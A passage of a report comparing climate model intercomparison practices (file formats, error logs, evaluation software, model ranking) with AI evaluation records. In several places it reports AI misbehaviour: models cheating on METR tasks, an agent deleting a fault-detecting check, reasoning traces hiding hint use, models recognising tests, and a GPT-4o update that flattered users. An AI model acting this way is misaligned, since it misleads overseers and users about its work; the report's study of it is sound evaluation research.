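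A company that lost a vote could still refuse to run the test. The European Commission's AI Office might be able to use the EU AI Act to prevent this in Europe. Elsewhere, the institutes could run the test themselves once the AI model was on sale, though probably only with its safety filters on.

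## Common formats for results

Outsiders may be unable to compare results from two centres that ran the same experiment if each centre records them differently. They need to be able to open the files, understand what the numbers mean and find out how each centre produced them. Climate scientists took years to make this routine, and AI testers have only recently begun to try.

### Files that describe themselves

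The groups in the first AMIP exercise stored their output as Fortran binary files, which are little more than long rows of numbers. A reader who finds 15.2 in such a file needs a separate note to know whether it is a temperature, a wind speed or a day's rainfall, and which place and month it belongs to. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, programmers developed netCDF, a file format that stores numbers together with a description of them.

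But netCDF doesn't force anyone to write a useful description. One centre could label a variable "temperature" and another "T2", and neither would have to give units. Since 2003 climate scientists have had rules for this, the Climate and Forecast (CF) conventions. Earth System Grid's *NetCDF Header* displays the description in a file of temperatures from a regional climate model of North America. It includes these entries:

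| Entry | Value | Use to a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Original name | TEMP at 2 M | The modelling group's own name for the quantity |
| Variable name | tas | The short name that CMIP also uses |
| Standard name | air_temperature | The CF name, the same for every model |
| Units | K | Temperatures are in kelvin |
| Cell methods | Mean within years, then over years | Each number is a long-term average |
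| Missing value | 1.0E20 | This number marks a box without data |

The file contains 12 × 140 × 148 = 248,640 numbers, one for each calendar month in each grid box. CF uses the same standard name for a day's average temperature and its highest temperature, so without the "cell methods" entry, an analyst could compare one model's averages with another's maximums.

### Why the conventions took years

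In February 1995 a cooperative of American universities and a government agency released COARDS, a modest set of rules for coordinates, units and titles. According to Durack and colleagues, by 1997 the intercomparison archives had accumulated tens of thousands of files from dozens of model configurations, and centres still used different formats and names. That June, Gregory, Drach and Tett proposed much fuller rules for climate models. Meanwhile the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado was writing separate rules for its own model.

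At a meeting in December 1999, the two groups agreed to merge their work. Version 1.0 of the CF conventions came out in October 2003, almost four years later and more than eight years after COARDS.

Part of the delay probably came from the subject. Many ocean models don't use a simple grid of latitude and longitude, and a box on the coast may be half land, so the rules had to describe the shape of each box and the part of it that an average covers. Nobody was clearly in charge, either, and CF had no formal governing structure until 2006. Volunteers still maintain it, and they have had to define each of its roughly 4,900 standard names individually. They have also kept new versions compatible with old ones, so early adopters did not have to convert their files again.

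### One CMIP6 file name, piece by piece

CMIP added stricter rules of its own. Its organisers decided early on that each file should contain one variable, because most analysts need only a few variables and would otherwise download a lot of data they didn't want. They also drew up controlled vocabularies, which are lists of the permitted terms for things like experiments, models and institutions. Before CMIP6, different parts of CMIP's infrastructure kept their own copies of these lists, which did not always agree. The organisers then set up one public reference copy.

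Since CMIP5, the Data Reference Syntax has combined these terms into a unique label for each dataset. The *CMIP6 Data Information View* from the German Climate Computing Center (DKRZ) gives the example `tos_Omon_UKESM1-0-LL_historical_r1i1p1f2_gn_185001-194912.nc`.

| Piece | Meaning |
|---|---|
| tos | Sea surface temperature |
| Omon | From the table of monthly ocean variables |
| UKESM1-0-LL | The model, a UK Earth system model |
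| historical | The experiment |
| r1i1p1f2 | Which run of that experiment |
| gn | On the model's own ("native") grid |
| 185001-194912 | January 1850 to December 1949 |
| .nc | A netCDF file |

*CMIP6 Global Attributes, DRS, Filenames, Directory Structure, and CV's* (Taylor, Juckes and colleagues, 2018) defines the four numbers in "r1i1p1f2" as the starting point of the run (r), the method of setting the starting conditions (i), the version of the model's physics (p) and the version of the forcing data (f). A reader can tell that this run used version 2 of the forcing data, but not how version 2 differs from version 1. Each centre numbers its versions independently, so one centre's f1 and another's f2 could be the same data. The reader has to look up the differences in the documentation, where the field for explaining them is recommended but not required.

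The date of the dataset's current version, 27 June 2019, is in the folder path but not in the file name. DKRZ also lists a checksum for each file, a string of characters calculated from the file's contents. If two people calculate the checksums of their copies and get the same string, they can be practically certain they have the same data.

Anyone who knows the scheme can easily read other names. For example, DKRZ also lists `tas_Amon_BCC-CSM2-MR_historical_r1i1p1f1_gn_185001-201412.nc`, which contains monthly near-surface air temperatures from a Beijing Climate Center model for the whole historical run.

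CMIP7 names its files differently from CMIP6. Taylor, Troussellier and colleagues (2026), in *CMIP7 Global Attributes, Filenames, Directory Path, and CVs*, drop table names such as "Omon" and add codes for how modellers sampled the variable. For example, "tavg-h2m" means an average over time at a height of two metres. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that any program written to interpret CMIP6 names will break, but think the new names are worth the disruption because they will last longer. Analysts have to rewrite their scripts even though the old names contained the same information.

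### What centres pay

Converting model output to this format was a burden for CMIP3 modelling groups, some of which had never used it before. The Livermore programme wrote software called the Climate Model Output Rewriter (CMOR) to help them. A centre gives CMOR its model output and some information about the run, and CMOR checks them against CMIP's tables of variables and writes a file that follows the rules. Climate scientists now call the conversion "CMORization" even when they use other software.

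Besides the programming, a scientist has to match each of the model's variables to CMIP's definition. For example, CMIP requires precipitation in kilograms per square metre per second. A millimetre of rain on a square metre weighs one kilogram, so a centre whose model reports 5 mm a day must divide by the 86,400 seconds in a day to get about 0.000058. If the centre skipped this step but labelled the file with CMIP's units, its reported rainfall would be 86,400 times too high.

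The number of variables that CMIP requested grew from 143 in CMIP3 to 2,062 in CMIP6, though some were not supplied by any centre. Durack and colleagues don't estimate the labour involved. If matching and checking one variable took two hours, a centre that supplied 1,000 of them would need 2,000 hours, or more than a year of one person's work. The centre could reuse much of that work in the next phase, though, if its model's code didn't change much.

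The requirements are still growing. CMIP's guidance for CMIP7 recommends CMOR without requiring it, but files must pass automatic quality checks before they can enter the archive. Centres must also store the data in blocks of at least four mebibytes, so that analysts can read part of a file over the internet without downloading all of it. CMIP offers free software that rearranges the files.

### How AI testers record results

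AI test results come in several formats. The UK AI Security Institute's testing software, Inspect, writes a detailed log of each run. HELM, a set of benchmarks from Stanford University, saves each run as several linked files. Developers mostly report scores in system cards and in model cards, which are shorter documents about a model and its intended uses. A newer project, Every Eval Ever, tries to put all of these results into one format.

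| Format | What it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect log | Settings, tools, limits, messages, scores | The purpose and known weaknesses of the benchmark |
| HELM files | Settings, prompts, answers, a score for each question | Some details of the software that ran the model |
| Model and system cards | Headline scores, intended uses, safety findings | Usually most settings and nearly all answers |
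| Every Eval Ever | Who ran the test, the model, settings, the meaning of the score, sometimes the answers | Whatever the original source did not report |

According to the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*, researchers from many institutions launched Every Eval Ever in February 2026. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 40 researchers gave structured feedback on the format and about 110 more commented informally. The team also wrote converters, which do for Inspect and HELM logs roughly what CMOR does for climate output. By May 2026 the project had collected more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks, from sources that used 31 different formats.

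Unlike CMIP, the project accepts incomplete records. If it had required every field, it would have had to reject most existing results. More than 70% of its records come from alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing preprints, so many of them probably contain little beyond a score from a research paper. Averaged over the 31 formats, only 23% of records include the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly an AI model chooses its next token. Only 27% identify the service that ran the model.

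*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined these records with descriptions of the benchmarks and looked for a few settings needed to repeat each test. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of these settings. The records for tests of AI agents all omitted the plan the agent followed and the limits on its resources.

Reuel and colleagues found 180 cases in which a developer and an independent group had both reported results for the same model on the same benchmark. In these cases, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the independent groups' records contained 16.6% of them on average. Some developers may have published their settings somewhere the software did not search, but a researcher who relies on these records still would not have them.

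Even a detailed record may not be enough to repeat a result. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 HELM benchmarks on three models and compared their scores with the official ones, question by question. On one benchmark, the two sets of results had no questions in common because a change in the data-processing software put the examples in a different order. On another, the official answers from a model called Pythia were empty and scored zero, but in the rerun Pythia gave real answers and got low scores. The team could find these discrepancies because HELM published the individual answers. The averages alone would have shown a small difference with no way to explain it.

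OpenEval, another shared repository, is organised around individual questions, each stored with its responses and statistics. That could be a better starting point for an AI counterpart to the CMIP archive, since individual answers can't be recovered from an average.

### When the set-up decides the score

Reported scores for LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a knowledge test, include both 63.7 and 48.8. Batzner and colleagues trace the 15-point gap to different evaluation harnesses.

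They also show how much perplexity, OpenAI's suggested shared measure, depends on the unit of text. For two open models and the same text, they calculated it per token and per word:

| Model | Perplexity per token | Perplexity per word |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 12.29 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 8.79 |

OPT's perplexity is about twice Llama's per token but only 1.4 times Llama's per word. No fixed factor converts one measure into the other, because the conversion depends on the number of tokens per word. This number equals ln(word perplexity)/ln(token perplexity), and is about 1.05 for OPT and 1.28 for Llama.

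The harness also affects the scores of frontier models. On 3 September 2026 ARC Prize reported two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its newest set of interactive puzzles. The model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which does not depend on any one company's features, and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing context (the part of its earlier work that the model can still see). A puzzle that takes many steps is probably much harder for a model that loses track of what it has already tried.

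ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the figure for comparing Astra with other companies' models. The 99.9% is still informative, since Astra's customers can use OpenAI's features too. But a reader who sees only "99.9% on ARC-AGI-3" can't tell which harness ARC Prize used.

Sometimes results differ because of choices made after the test is over. In June 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on whether it counted runs in which the model had cheated as failures, left them out, or counted them as successes. Suppose a hypothetical model makes 20 attempts at 16-hour tasks, of which 6 are honest successes, 6 involve cheating and 8 are honest failures. Under METR's curve, the horizon in hours is h = 16 × 2^(x/k), where x is the log-odds of success and k is how much each doubling of task length lowers those log-odds.

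| Treatment of the 6 cheating runs | Success rate | Horizon if k = 1 | Horizon if k = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 6/20 = 30% | 8.9 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Leave out | 6/14 = 43% | 13 hours | 7.2 hours |
| Count as successes | 12/20 = 60% | 21 hours | 49 hours |

When k is small, the model's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a moderate change in the success rate can change the horizon enormously.

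None of the three treatments is clearly correct. If a tester counts cheating as failure, the horizon may be too low, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving the runs out makes the horizon too high if the model mostly cheats on tasks it can't solve, because the remaining tasks are the easier ones.

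### What a shared AI record would need

The following fields would remove most of these ambiguities. They are examples based on the CMIP rules and the AI formats above.

1. Model: the exact version, its reasoning setting, the service that ran it, and whether the safety filters were on.
2. Test: its version, which set of questions the tester used, and how many.
3. Harness: its name and version, the tools available, and the method of managing context.
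4. Limits: the tokens, time, money and attempts allowed for each task.
5. Generation settings: the temperature and the maximum length of an answer.
6. Scoring: the measure, its units, who or what graded the answers, and whether the score is an average or the best of several attempts.
7. Irregular runs: the definition of cheating, the number of runs that met it, and how the tester counted them.
8. Uncertainty: the number of repeated runs and the standard error.
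9. Source: who ran the test, who paid for it, and when.
10. Answers: a link to the full answers with a checksum, or the reason for withholding them.

The third field would have distinguished Astra's two scores. With the seventh field and the answers, any reader could calculate all three of METR's horizons and choose the one that suits their question.

Every Eval Ever already has a place for most of this information. No top-level field in its format covers cheating, although a tester could describe it in the additional details. A fixed list of options, such as "failure", "excluded" and "success", would be better than a free description because a program could then find every result that used the same rule. CMIP's controlled vocabularies work this way.

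A common protocol would also have to be stricter than Every Eval Ever about missing information. It could require all ten fields for results from the core tests and accept partial records for everything else, to keep older results. Conversion should take developers less work than it takes climate centres, because a test harness can write most of the fields automatically. A company with an internal harness would have to build a converter, but probably only once for each major version.

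Some companies might not want to publish the instructions and tools in their harness. They could still give the harness a name and a version number, as climate centres do with the "f2" in a file name. Readers wouldn't know what was in it, but they could see when two scores came from different harnesses.

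## What can be learned from published outputs alone

CMIP obliges centres to share their models' output but not the source code, which outsiders usually can't get. García-Rodríguez, Rodeiro-Iglesias and Añel (2026), in *Code accessibility and code quality across phases of the models*, looked for the code of every model from CMIP1 to CMIP6, first through download links and then by email and telephone. They obtained it for 18 of the 121 coupled models: one from CMIP3, ten from CMIP5 and seven from CMIP6. (One sentence in their paper gives 59 of 121, but 59 appears to be the total for all 262 models in the study, coupled or not.)

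Nobody had preserved the code from the first two phases of CMIP. The researchers surveyed the groups that refused their requests to ask why, and none answered. They suspect the reasons were legal restrictions, code inherited from other institutions, and poor archiving. They know of no evidence that CMIP's scientific results are wrong, but worry that critics could use the missing code to cast doubt on them.

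CMIP's success has depended mostly on output from programs that outsiders haven't read. This suggests that a common protocol for AI could work even if developers kept their weights private.

### Errors that users found

Users of CMIP3 data who noticed something odd emailed the Livermore programme, which listed the problem on a website and told the centre responsible. According to Durack and colleagues, such reports led to the retraction of every simulation from one centre because its model had a significant bug.

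Published output alone can reveal a fault in a climate model. Suppose the archive shows that a simulated planet takes in 2 watts per square metre more than it gives off for a century. That is enough energy to warm the whole ocean by about 0.6°C. If the simulated ocean hasn't warmed, the program is losing energy somewhere, and its developers need to find out where.

After CMIP5, the Institut Pierre-Simon Laplace in Paris developed a public database of errors, and CMIP6 adopted it. By November 2024 it listed 462 issues, and centres had resolved more than half of them by adding missing descriptions or remaking the data. The CMIP3 list contained 122 issues and the CMIP5 list 84.

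These counts are a poor measure of quality. CMIP3 had about three listed errors per terabyte and CMIP6 about 0.03, but the newer data aren't necessarily a hundred times cleaner, because one entry can cover many files and fewer than a quarter of the groups in CMIP6 used the log at all. Reporting was voluntary, and the data managers who would have done it were short of time. Since July 2023 any user has been able to submit an issue, but the centre that supplied the data moderates the submission. An AI developer shouldn't be the only moderator of issues reported in its own data, because it has a product to protect.

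### What the output did not explain

Outsiders can often tell from output that two models behave differently, but not why. For CMIP5, a European project built a system for recording how each model worked and how the centre had run it. The system came late and was hard to use, so its maintainers entered much of the information themselves after CMIP5 had ended. IPCC authors still used the descriptions in their 2013 assessment. Developers built a new system for CMIP6, but it also came late.

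Without good documentation, scientists who wanted to link a model's construction to its simulated climate had to search publications or work backwards from the results. Durack and colleagues call searching publications "painstaking and incomplete".

Differences in input data made it harder to compare climate models from their published outputs. In CMIP5, the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory and NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies used different estimates of the Sun's output, volcanic aerosol and land use in their historical runs. If one model had warmed 0.2°C more than the other, an analyst with only the temperatures could not have told how much of the gap came from the models rather than the inputs. CMIP6 addressed this by publishing a common set of input files. An undocumented evaluation harness causes the same uncertainty in AI results.

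### Machine-learned climate models

The AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP) applies CMIP's method to climate models that learn from data, including some built by companies. Climate scientists Nikolay Koldunov and Christian Lessig proposed it in late 2024. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, has led the first phase.

*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) reports on eight models from six groups: Ai2, Google Research, NVIDIA, the University of Washington (working with NVIDIA), the University of Maryland, and the ArchesWeather group, which includes researchers from Google DeepMind. Google Research and the ArchesWeather group entered two models each.

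The groups could train their models only on data from 1979 to 2014 in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical weather model. The organisers reserved 2015 to 2024 for testing. They barred carbon dioxide as an input because its concentration has risen steadily, so a machine-learned model can infer the date from it and memorise when particular El Niño events happened. *AIMIP Phase 1 Specification* (Bretherton, 2025) asked groups not to "game" the reserved decade and to report any run that broke down.

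Each group ran the AMIP experiment, which uses observed sea temperatures and sea ice, five times for 1979 to 2024 to show how much the results vary by chance. The organisers compared the output with ERA5 and with a conventional model, GFDL-CM4.

*Introducing AIMIP* (Henn, 2026) reports that most of the AI models came closer than GFDL-CM4 to the average climate in ERA5, and that the best halved the error in fields such as near-surface air temperature. The comparison favours the AI models because they learned from ERA5, while GFDL-CM4 was not tuned to it. Most of the AI models also reproduced the effects of El Niño. They tended to underestimate how much the weather varies from day to day, typically by 2% to 10%, except for rainfall.

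The reserved decade was harder. Google's models, the ArchesWeather pair and the University of Washington's DLESyM tracked its extra warming fairly well, while the models from Ai2, NVIDIA and Maryland fell short. An earlier version of Ai2's model that received carbon dioxide as an input had captured the warming trend, so the ban on that input probably explains Ai2's shortfall.

The groups then repeated the run twice, once with the whole ocean surface 2°C warmer and once with it 4°C warmer. No observations exist for such a world, but physical models consistently predict that land would warm more than sea.

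| Models | Result with a warmer ocean |
|---|---|
| Google's NeuralGCM-HRD, DLESyM | Warming close to GFDL-CM4's, with more over land |
| ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen | General warming, but no extra warming over land |
| Ai2's ACE2.1-ERA5, NVIDIA's cBottle, Maryland's MD-1.5 | Too little warming over the ocean, and cooling over land |

These AI models had reproduced the recent climate well, yet they simulated land cooling beside a hotter ocean, which is implausible. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, argue that learning responses to warming from observations alone appears infeasible, and that developers must stress-test AI climate models under conditions outside the historical record. Testers of language models have a similar reason to include tasks unlike those in training.

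The output alone did not show why the models diverged. Henn and colleagues suspected that the cause was the artificial sea temperatures that modellers supply over land. But the ArchesWeather, NVIDIA and Maryland models all filled the land with fixed values, and only the ArchesWeather pair warmed there. Outsiders can investigate further because AIMIP asked for detailed documentation and open weights, which is more than CMIP asks for. The code for training and running all eight models is in a public archive.

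Documentation also showed that DLESyM's developers had trained it on data up to June 2016, which included 18 months of the test decade. This overlap could not have been seen in the output. Henn and colleagues disclose it and warn that it may have helped the model.

AIMIP shows that companies will share a great deal in a scientific comparison. But Google and NVIDIA get little of their income from these models, so this is weak evidence about what they would do with a frontier language model. Ai2 both ran the evaluation and entered its own model, but it reported that model's failures plainly, and anyone can recheck the scores from the public data.

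### What counts as output for a language model

The organisers of a climate intercomparison choose how much of each model's output to keep. In CMIP1, centres supplied only long-term averages for most variables, but month-by-month values for three: surface air temperature, rainfall and sea-level pressure. The month-by-month values made far broader research possible, and in 2000 the organisers asked centres for much more detail. An AI developer that publishes only scores limits research in the same way as a CMIP1 centre that supplied only averages.

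There are three kinds of record below the score, each of them more informative and more sensitive than the last:

| Record | What outsiders could check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Whether the tester marked them correctly | Answers can spoil secret questions |
| Full transcripts, including the use of tools | Whether the AI model cheated or the test was broken | They may contain attack methods or private data |
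| Reasoning traces, the text an AI model writes before it answers | Whether it considered something its answer conceals | Rivals can learn a lot from them |

Final answers are probably enough for a multiple-choice test, but not for an agent that works for hours on a computer. Two agents might both report that they fixed a fault, and only the transcripts would show that one of them had deleted the check that detected the fault.

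Reasoning traces are useful but unreliable. In 2025 Anthropic researchers slipped hints into test questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the trace mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. An archive of traces could help outsiders find bad intentions, but a clean trace would not prove that there were none.

### Reasons to withhold transcripts

The transcripts that matter most for safety are often too dangerous to publish. If a test measures whether an AI model can help someone make a pathogen more infectious, a successful answer is a set of instructions for doing so. Most software and general knowledge tests don't carry this risk, so it can't justify withholding all transcripts.

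Rivals could realistically train their own models on even a small collection of published transcripts. OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons for hiding the raw reasoning of its o1 model in 2024. In early 2025 an academic team trained an open model called s1 on just 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Google model, and s1 beat an early version of o1 on some competition mathematics. Publishing only final answers adds less risk, because any rival can already buy them once the AI model is on sale.

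Privacy is a serious concern if developers draw test material from their customers' conversations, but less so for a common core of tests, since testers would write those tasks themselves. Transcripts of agents at work may also include passwords or details of other companies' systems.

Any exception to full publication lets a developer hide failures. Suppose a company runs 2,000 tests, publishes 1,900 transcripts and withholds 100 as hazardous. If 19 of the published runs are failures, the failure rate looks like 1%. If all 100 withheld runs are also failures, the true rate is 119 out of 2,000, or about 6%. Readers can calculate this upper limit only if they know how many transcripts were withheld, so a protocol should require companies to publish that number.

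### Graded access and trusted intermediaries

Climate scientists once had to register a project to get CMIP data, and an AI archive could adopt a similar rule for sensitive material. Anyone could download ordinary answers. Registered researchers who agreed not to train models on the data could read agent transcripts. Only a few vetted specialists would see the hazardous transcripts, perhaps on computers that prevent copying. The agreements would deter a university from misusing the data more than they would an anonymous rival, so the archive would have to verify applicants' identities.

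A trusted party could also hold the records and release only results. OpenSAFELY, a British platform for research on health records, works this way. Researchers write their analysis using dummy data, the platform runs it on real patients' records, and staff check the results before release. An AI archive could let researchers count how often each company's model tried to get round a restriction, without showing them the methods it tried.

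This would suit questions that researchers can state in advance. It would work less well for finding problems nobody has thought of, which people often notice while browsing. The trusted party could partly make up for this by letting a few outsiders read a random sample of the full records.

### Whether the tested model is the one people use

In CMIP, planners usually use the same simulations that scientists check. An engineer can download the same file of projected rainfall that an analyst examined and found no fault in. A language model produces new output for each user, so a published transcript is only evidence of what the model will do for someone else, provided that person gets the same model.

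Published outputs may not come from the model that a company releases. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers, and it came second. The version that Meta released to the public ranked around 32nd when LMArena added it. Outsiders could make that comparison because Meta had published the weights of the released version.

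For a model with private weights, outsiders could ask the public version the archived questions and compare the answers. Suppose the model refused 30% of 1,000 requests in the archive and the public version refuses 36%. The standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.33 × 0.67/1,000), or about 2 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the cause could be a different model, a new safety filter or different hidden instructions, and outsiders couldn't tell which. They also couldn't make this comparison for a model that the company uses only internally.

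A match would not stay valid for long either, because companies often update an AI model without changing its name. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o in April 2025, then withdrew the update within days because it had made the model too flattering. A developer could publish a checksum of the weights it tested, and an evaluator inside the company could confirm that the servers were running the same file. The evaluator would also have to check the filters and instructions.

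Even with identical software, an AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Joe Needham and colleagues showed in 2025 that models can recognise tests, by giving them a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, and people about 92%. A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave better in it, but an archive of test transcripts can't rule this out, because it has no transcripts from real use to compare them with.

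The missing evidence is in records of real use, which developers hold and can't simply publish. An evaluator with access to them could measure how often an AI model deceives its users and compare that with the rate in the archive. A higher rate in real use might only mean that users set harder tasks, so the evaluator would have to compare similar tasks before concluding that the AI model behaved better during testing.

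## Shared software for analysing the results

Even when every modelling centre uses the same file format, someone has to write a program that reads the files, makes the models' output comparable and calculates measures for evaluating it. Centres have usually used their own software and methods for this, which has made their results hard to compare. Climate scientists now share many of these programs.

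### What a recipe contains

Climate scientists distinguish between diagnostics and metrics. A diagnostic compares a model with observations or with other models, often in a map or graph. A metric summarises that comparison in a single number, such as an average error. A metric can show that a model simulates rainfall poorly, but a map is more likely to show why.

One widely used package is ESMValTool, the Earth System Model Evaluation Tool. Its users write a "recipe", a short text file which, according to ESMValTool's *Overview*, has four parts. The program then does the work that the recipe lists. ESMValTool's *An example recipe* (2023), written for a workshop, compares a Norwegian model with a European one:

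| Part | What the example contains |
|---|---|
| Documentation | A title, a description and the authors |
| Datasets | Monthly output from the historical runs of NorESM2-LM and EC-Earth3 |
| Preprocessors | Move both models to a grid of 1° boxes, average over the whole period, convert kelvin to degrees Celsius |
| Diagnostics | Run a script on the resulting maps of surface air temperature |

The two datasets use different grids, so the first preprocessing step is needed before a scientist can subtract one from the other box by box. A scientist can add a third model with one more line in the recipe. A critic who suspects that the choice of grid affected the result can change the line that sets the grid and run the recipe again.

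*Rapid Evaluation Framework for the CMIP7 Assessment Fast Track* (Hoffman, Hassler and colleagues, 2026) reports that ESMValTool attaches a record of the data and software to each result, and that IPCC authors used it for several chapters of the Sixth Assessment Report.

The Livermore programme, whose full name is the Program for Climate Model Diagnosis and Intercomparison (PCMDI), maintains the PCMDI Metrics Package. *Systematic and objective evaluation of Earth system models* (Lee, Gleckler and colleagues, 2024) describes the package, which specialises in summary statistics and calculates hundreds of them. For example, to judge the timing of a monsoon, it adds up the year's rain in five-day steps. In most regions it dates the start to when 20% of the total has fallen and the end to when 80% has. A model that is too dry all year can therefore still do well on timing.

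PCMDI has published these statistics for all the AMIP and historical runs in the CMIP archive, along with the versions of the code and data behind them, so a centre can compare a new model with dozens of older ones without downloading their output.

### One metric in small numbers

The root-mean-square error is the most common measure of how far a simulated field is from the observed one. Grid boxes shrink towards the poles, so each must be weighted by its area, which is roughly proportional to the cosine of its latitude.

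| Box | Weight | Observed | Simulated | Error | Weight × error² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equator | 1 | 27°C | 29°C | +2 | 4 |
| 60° north | 0.5 | 1°C | 0°C | −1 | 0.5 |
| 60° south | 0.5 | 0°C | 0°C | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 4.5 and the weights to 2. The mean squared error is 4.5/2 = 2.25, and its square root is 1.5°C. A plain weighted average of the errors would be only 0.75°C, because the cold box partly cancels the warm one. Real calculations work the same way, but with thousands of boxes and all twelve months.

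A temperature error of 1.5°C is hard to judge on its own, and it can't be compared directly with an error in rainfall, which has different units. *Performance metrics for climate models* (Gleckler, Taylor and Doutriaux, 2008) solved both problems by comparing each model's error with the median error of all the models. If E is a model's error and M is the median, the relative error is (E − M)/M. For example, if five models have errors of 1.2, 1.5, 2.0, 2.2 and 4.0°C, the median is 2.0°C. The second model's relative error is (1.5 − 2.0)/2.0 = −0.25, so its error is 25% smaller than the median. If the worst model's error doubled to 8.0°C, the median would not change, whereas the mean would rise and make the other four models look better.

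Gleckler and colleagues put the results in a coloured grid with a row for each variable and a column for each model. Blue meant that a model did better than was typical. They split each square diagonally to show the model's error against two sets of observations, and the two halves often differed. For rainfall outside the tropics, a model's relative error commonly changed by 10 percentage points depending on which observations they used.

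A relative error compares a model's error with the group's median error, so if every model's error halved, the relative errors would stay the same and wouldn't show the improvement. Lee and colleagues therefore measure the CMIP5 and CMIP6 models against one median for both groups, and also plot the errors in their original units.

### The Rapid Evaluation Framework

The organisers of CMIP6 had hoped to run such software automatically as each simulation entered the archive. *Systematic Benchmarking of Climate Models* (Hassler, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the technology was adequate, but some centres could not completely follow the file format that all had agreed on, and even trivial deviations stopped the programs.

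CMIP tried again with the Rapid Evaluation Framework, or REF, which combines ESMValTool and the PCMDI package with ILAMB and IOMB, two packages that mainly check how models simulate life and carbon on land and in the sea. Developers began work in October 2024 and released a first version for CMIP6 data on 7 October 2025. The version for CMIP7 followed in March 2026. It works in four steps:

1. The software registers new model output and the observations to compare it with.
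2. It works out which diagnostics the new files make possible, and uses a digital fingerprint of the data to skip any it has already done.
3. It runs those diagnostics, several at a time.
4. It puts the numbers and figures on a public website.

Output that breaks CMIP's naming rules doesn't get this automatic evaluation, which gives centres a practical reason to follow them.

The first version of the software has about five or six diagnostics in each of five areas: the atmosphere, the ocean and sea ice, the land, the Earth system as a whole, and the impacts of climate change. One measures how much Arctic sea ice a model loses in September for each degree of global warming, which earlier CMIP models have systematically underestimated. Others report quantities for which there are no direct observations, such as climate sensitivity. All the diagnostics use monthly averages, so they can't show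 whether a model produces realistic storms. Most also don't account for uncertainty in the observations.

Data centres in the archive network run the REF for everyone, but modelling centres and individual researchers can also run it on their own computers. This lets a modelling centre find errors before it publishes its data. The German aerospace centre describes IPCC authors as a key group of users (DLR, 2026). In earlier assessments, the scientists who assisted them had to produce many of the plots themselves. Planners can also use the results to choose models for regional studies.

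The shared format also lets people reuse the software on models its developers did not anticipate. Pallotta, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *A PMP-inspired Evaluation Framework for Assessing Deep-Learning Earth System Models*, applied the PCMDI package's diagnostics to two machine-learned climate models, Ai2's ACE2 and Google's NeuralGCM, and compared them with conventional CMIP models.

### Whether to rank climate models

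Anyone can turn a table of relative errors into a ranking by averaging each column and sorting the results. PCMDI scientists had been calculating such numbers for years and showing them to modellers at meetings, but they didn't publish them before 2008 because they feared that people would attach too much importance to them.

Gleckler and colleagues tested how much a model's rank changed from one variable to another. Models tend to get rainfall and outgoing heat radiation right or wrong together, yet a model's ranks on the two differed by an average of 3 places out of 24. Its ranks on air pressure at sea level and on the height of a pressure surface about 5 km up differed by an average of 6. Gleckler's group also averaged the relative errors into an overall index, but argued that using any single index was "unwarranted and scientifically unjustified". The index's equal weights were arbitrary,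 and different weights could have reordered the models.

An average can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose model A has a relative error of −0.3 on four variables and +0.9 on the fifth, while model B scores exactly 0 on all five. A ranks above B because its average error is lower, at −0.06. But if the fifth variable is rainfall, B is probably the better choice for anyone planning a reservoir.

The more serious objection is that a model can be accurate about today's climate and wrong about how it will change. Lee and colleagues describe a 2022 study, led by Mark Zelinka, of how clouds respond to warming. Models with more realistic present-day clouds tended to have a stronger response, but not one closer to the experts' best estimate. However, no model with poor present-day clouds had a response that agreed well with the experts. A good score on the present therefore looks necessary but not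 sufficient for getting the response to warming right. The study compared the models' responses with expert judgement, though, not with observed change.

Some people still want to sort models by merit. A planner who can use only five of fifty models has to choose among them, and treating them all equally gives bad ones as much influence as good ones. Metamodel's *How to judge a model beauty contest?* argues for minimum standards on several measures. A model would have to meet all of them but gain nothing by exceeding them, so its developers would have less reason to chase a score. With a limit of +0.2 on each variable, model A would fail and model B would pass.

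CMIP's organisers publish the results but decline to rank the models. The REF converts some errors into scores between 0 and 1, but Hoffman and colleagues say these are not meant to separate good models from bad. They ask users to look at the maps behind a score and pick models that suit their own question. Lee and colleagues also leave ranking to the users of their package. Anyone could still rank the models in minutes, because CMIP (2026) offers the REF's results as spreadsheet files. But CMIP endorses no ranking, and a centre whose model does badly on one variable can point to its results on others.

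AI developers would find it harder to use the median as a baseline, because there are so few of them. Suppose six developers' models give harmful replies to 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 10% of test prompts. The median is 4%, so the model at 3% is 25% better than the median. If the two worst developers withdraw, the median falls to 2.5%, and the same model is 20% worse than the median. Organisers could avoid this by using a fixed reference model, as AILuminate does.

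### Software for testing AI models

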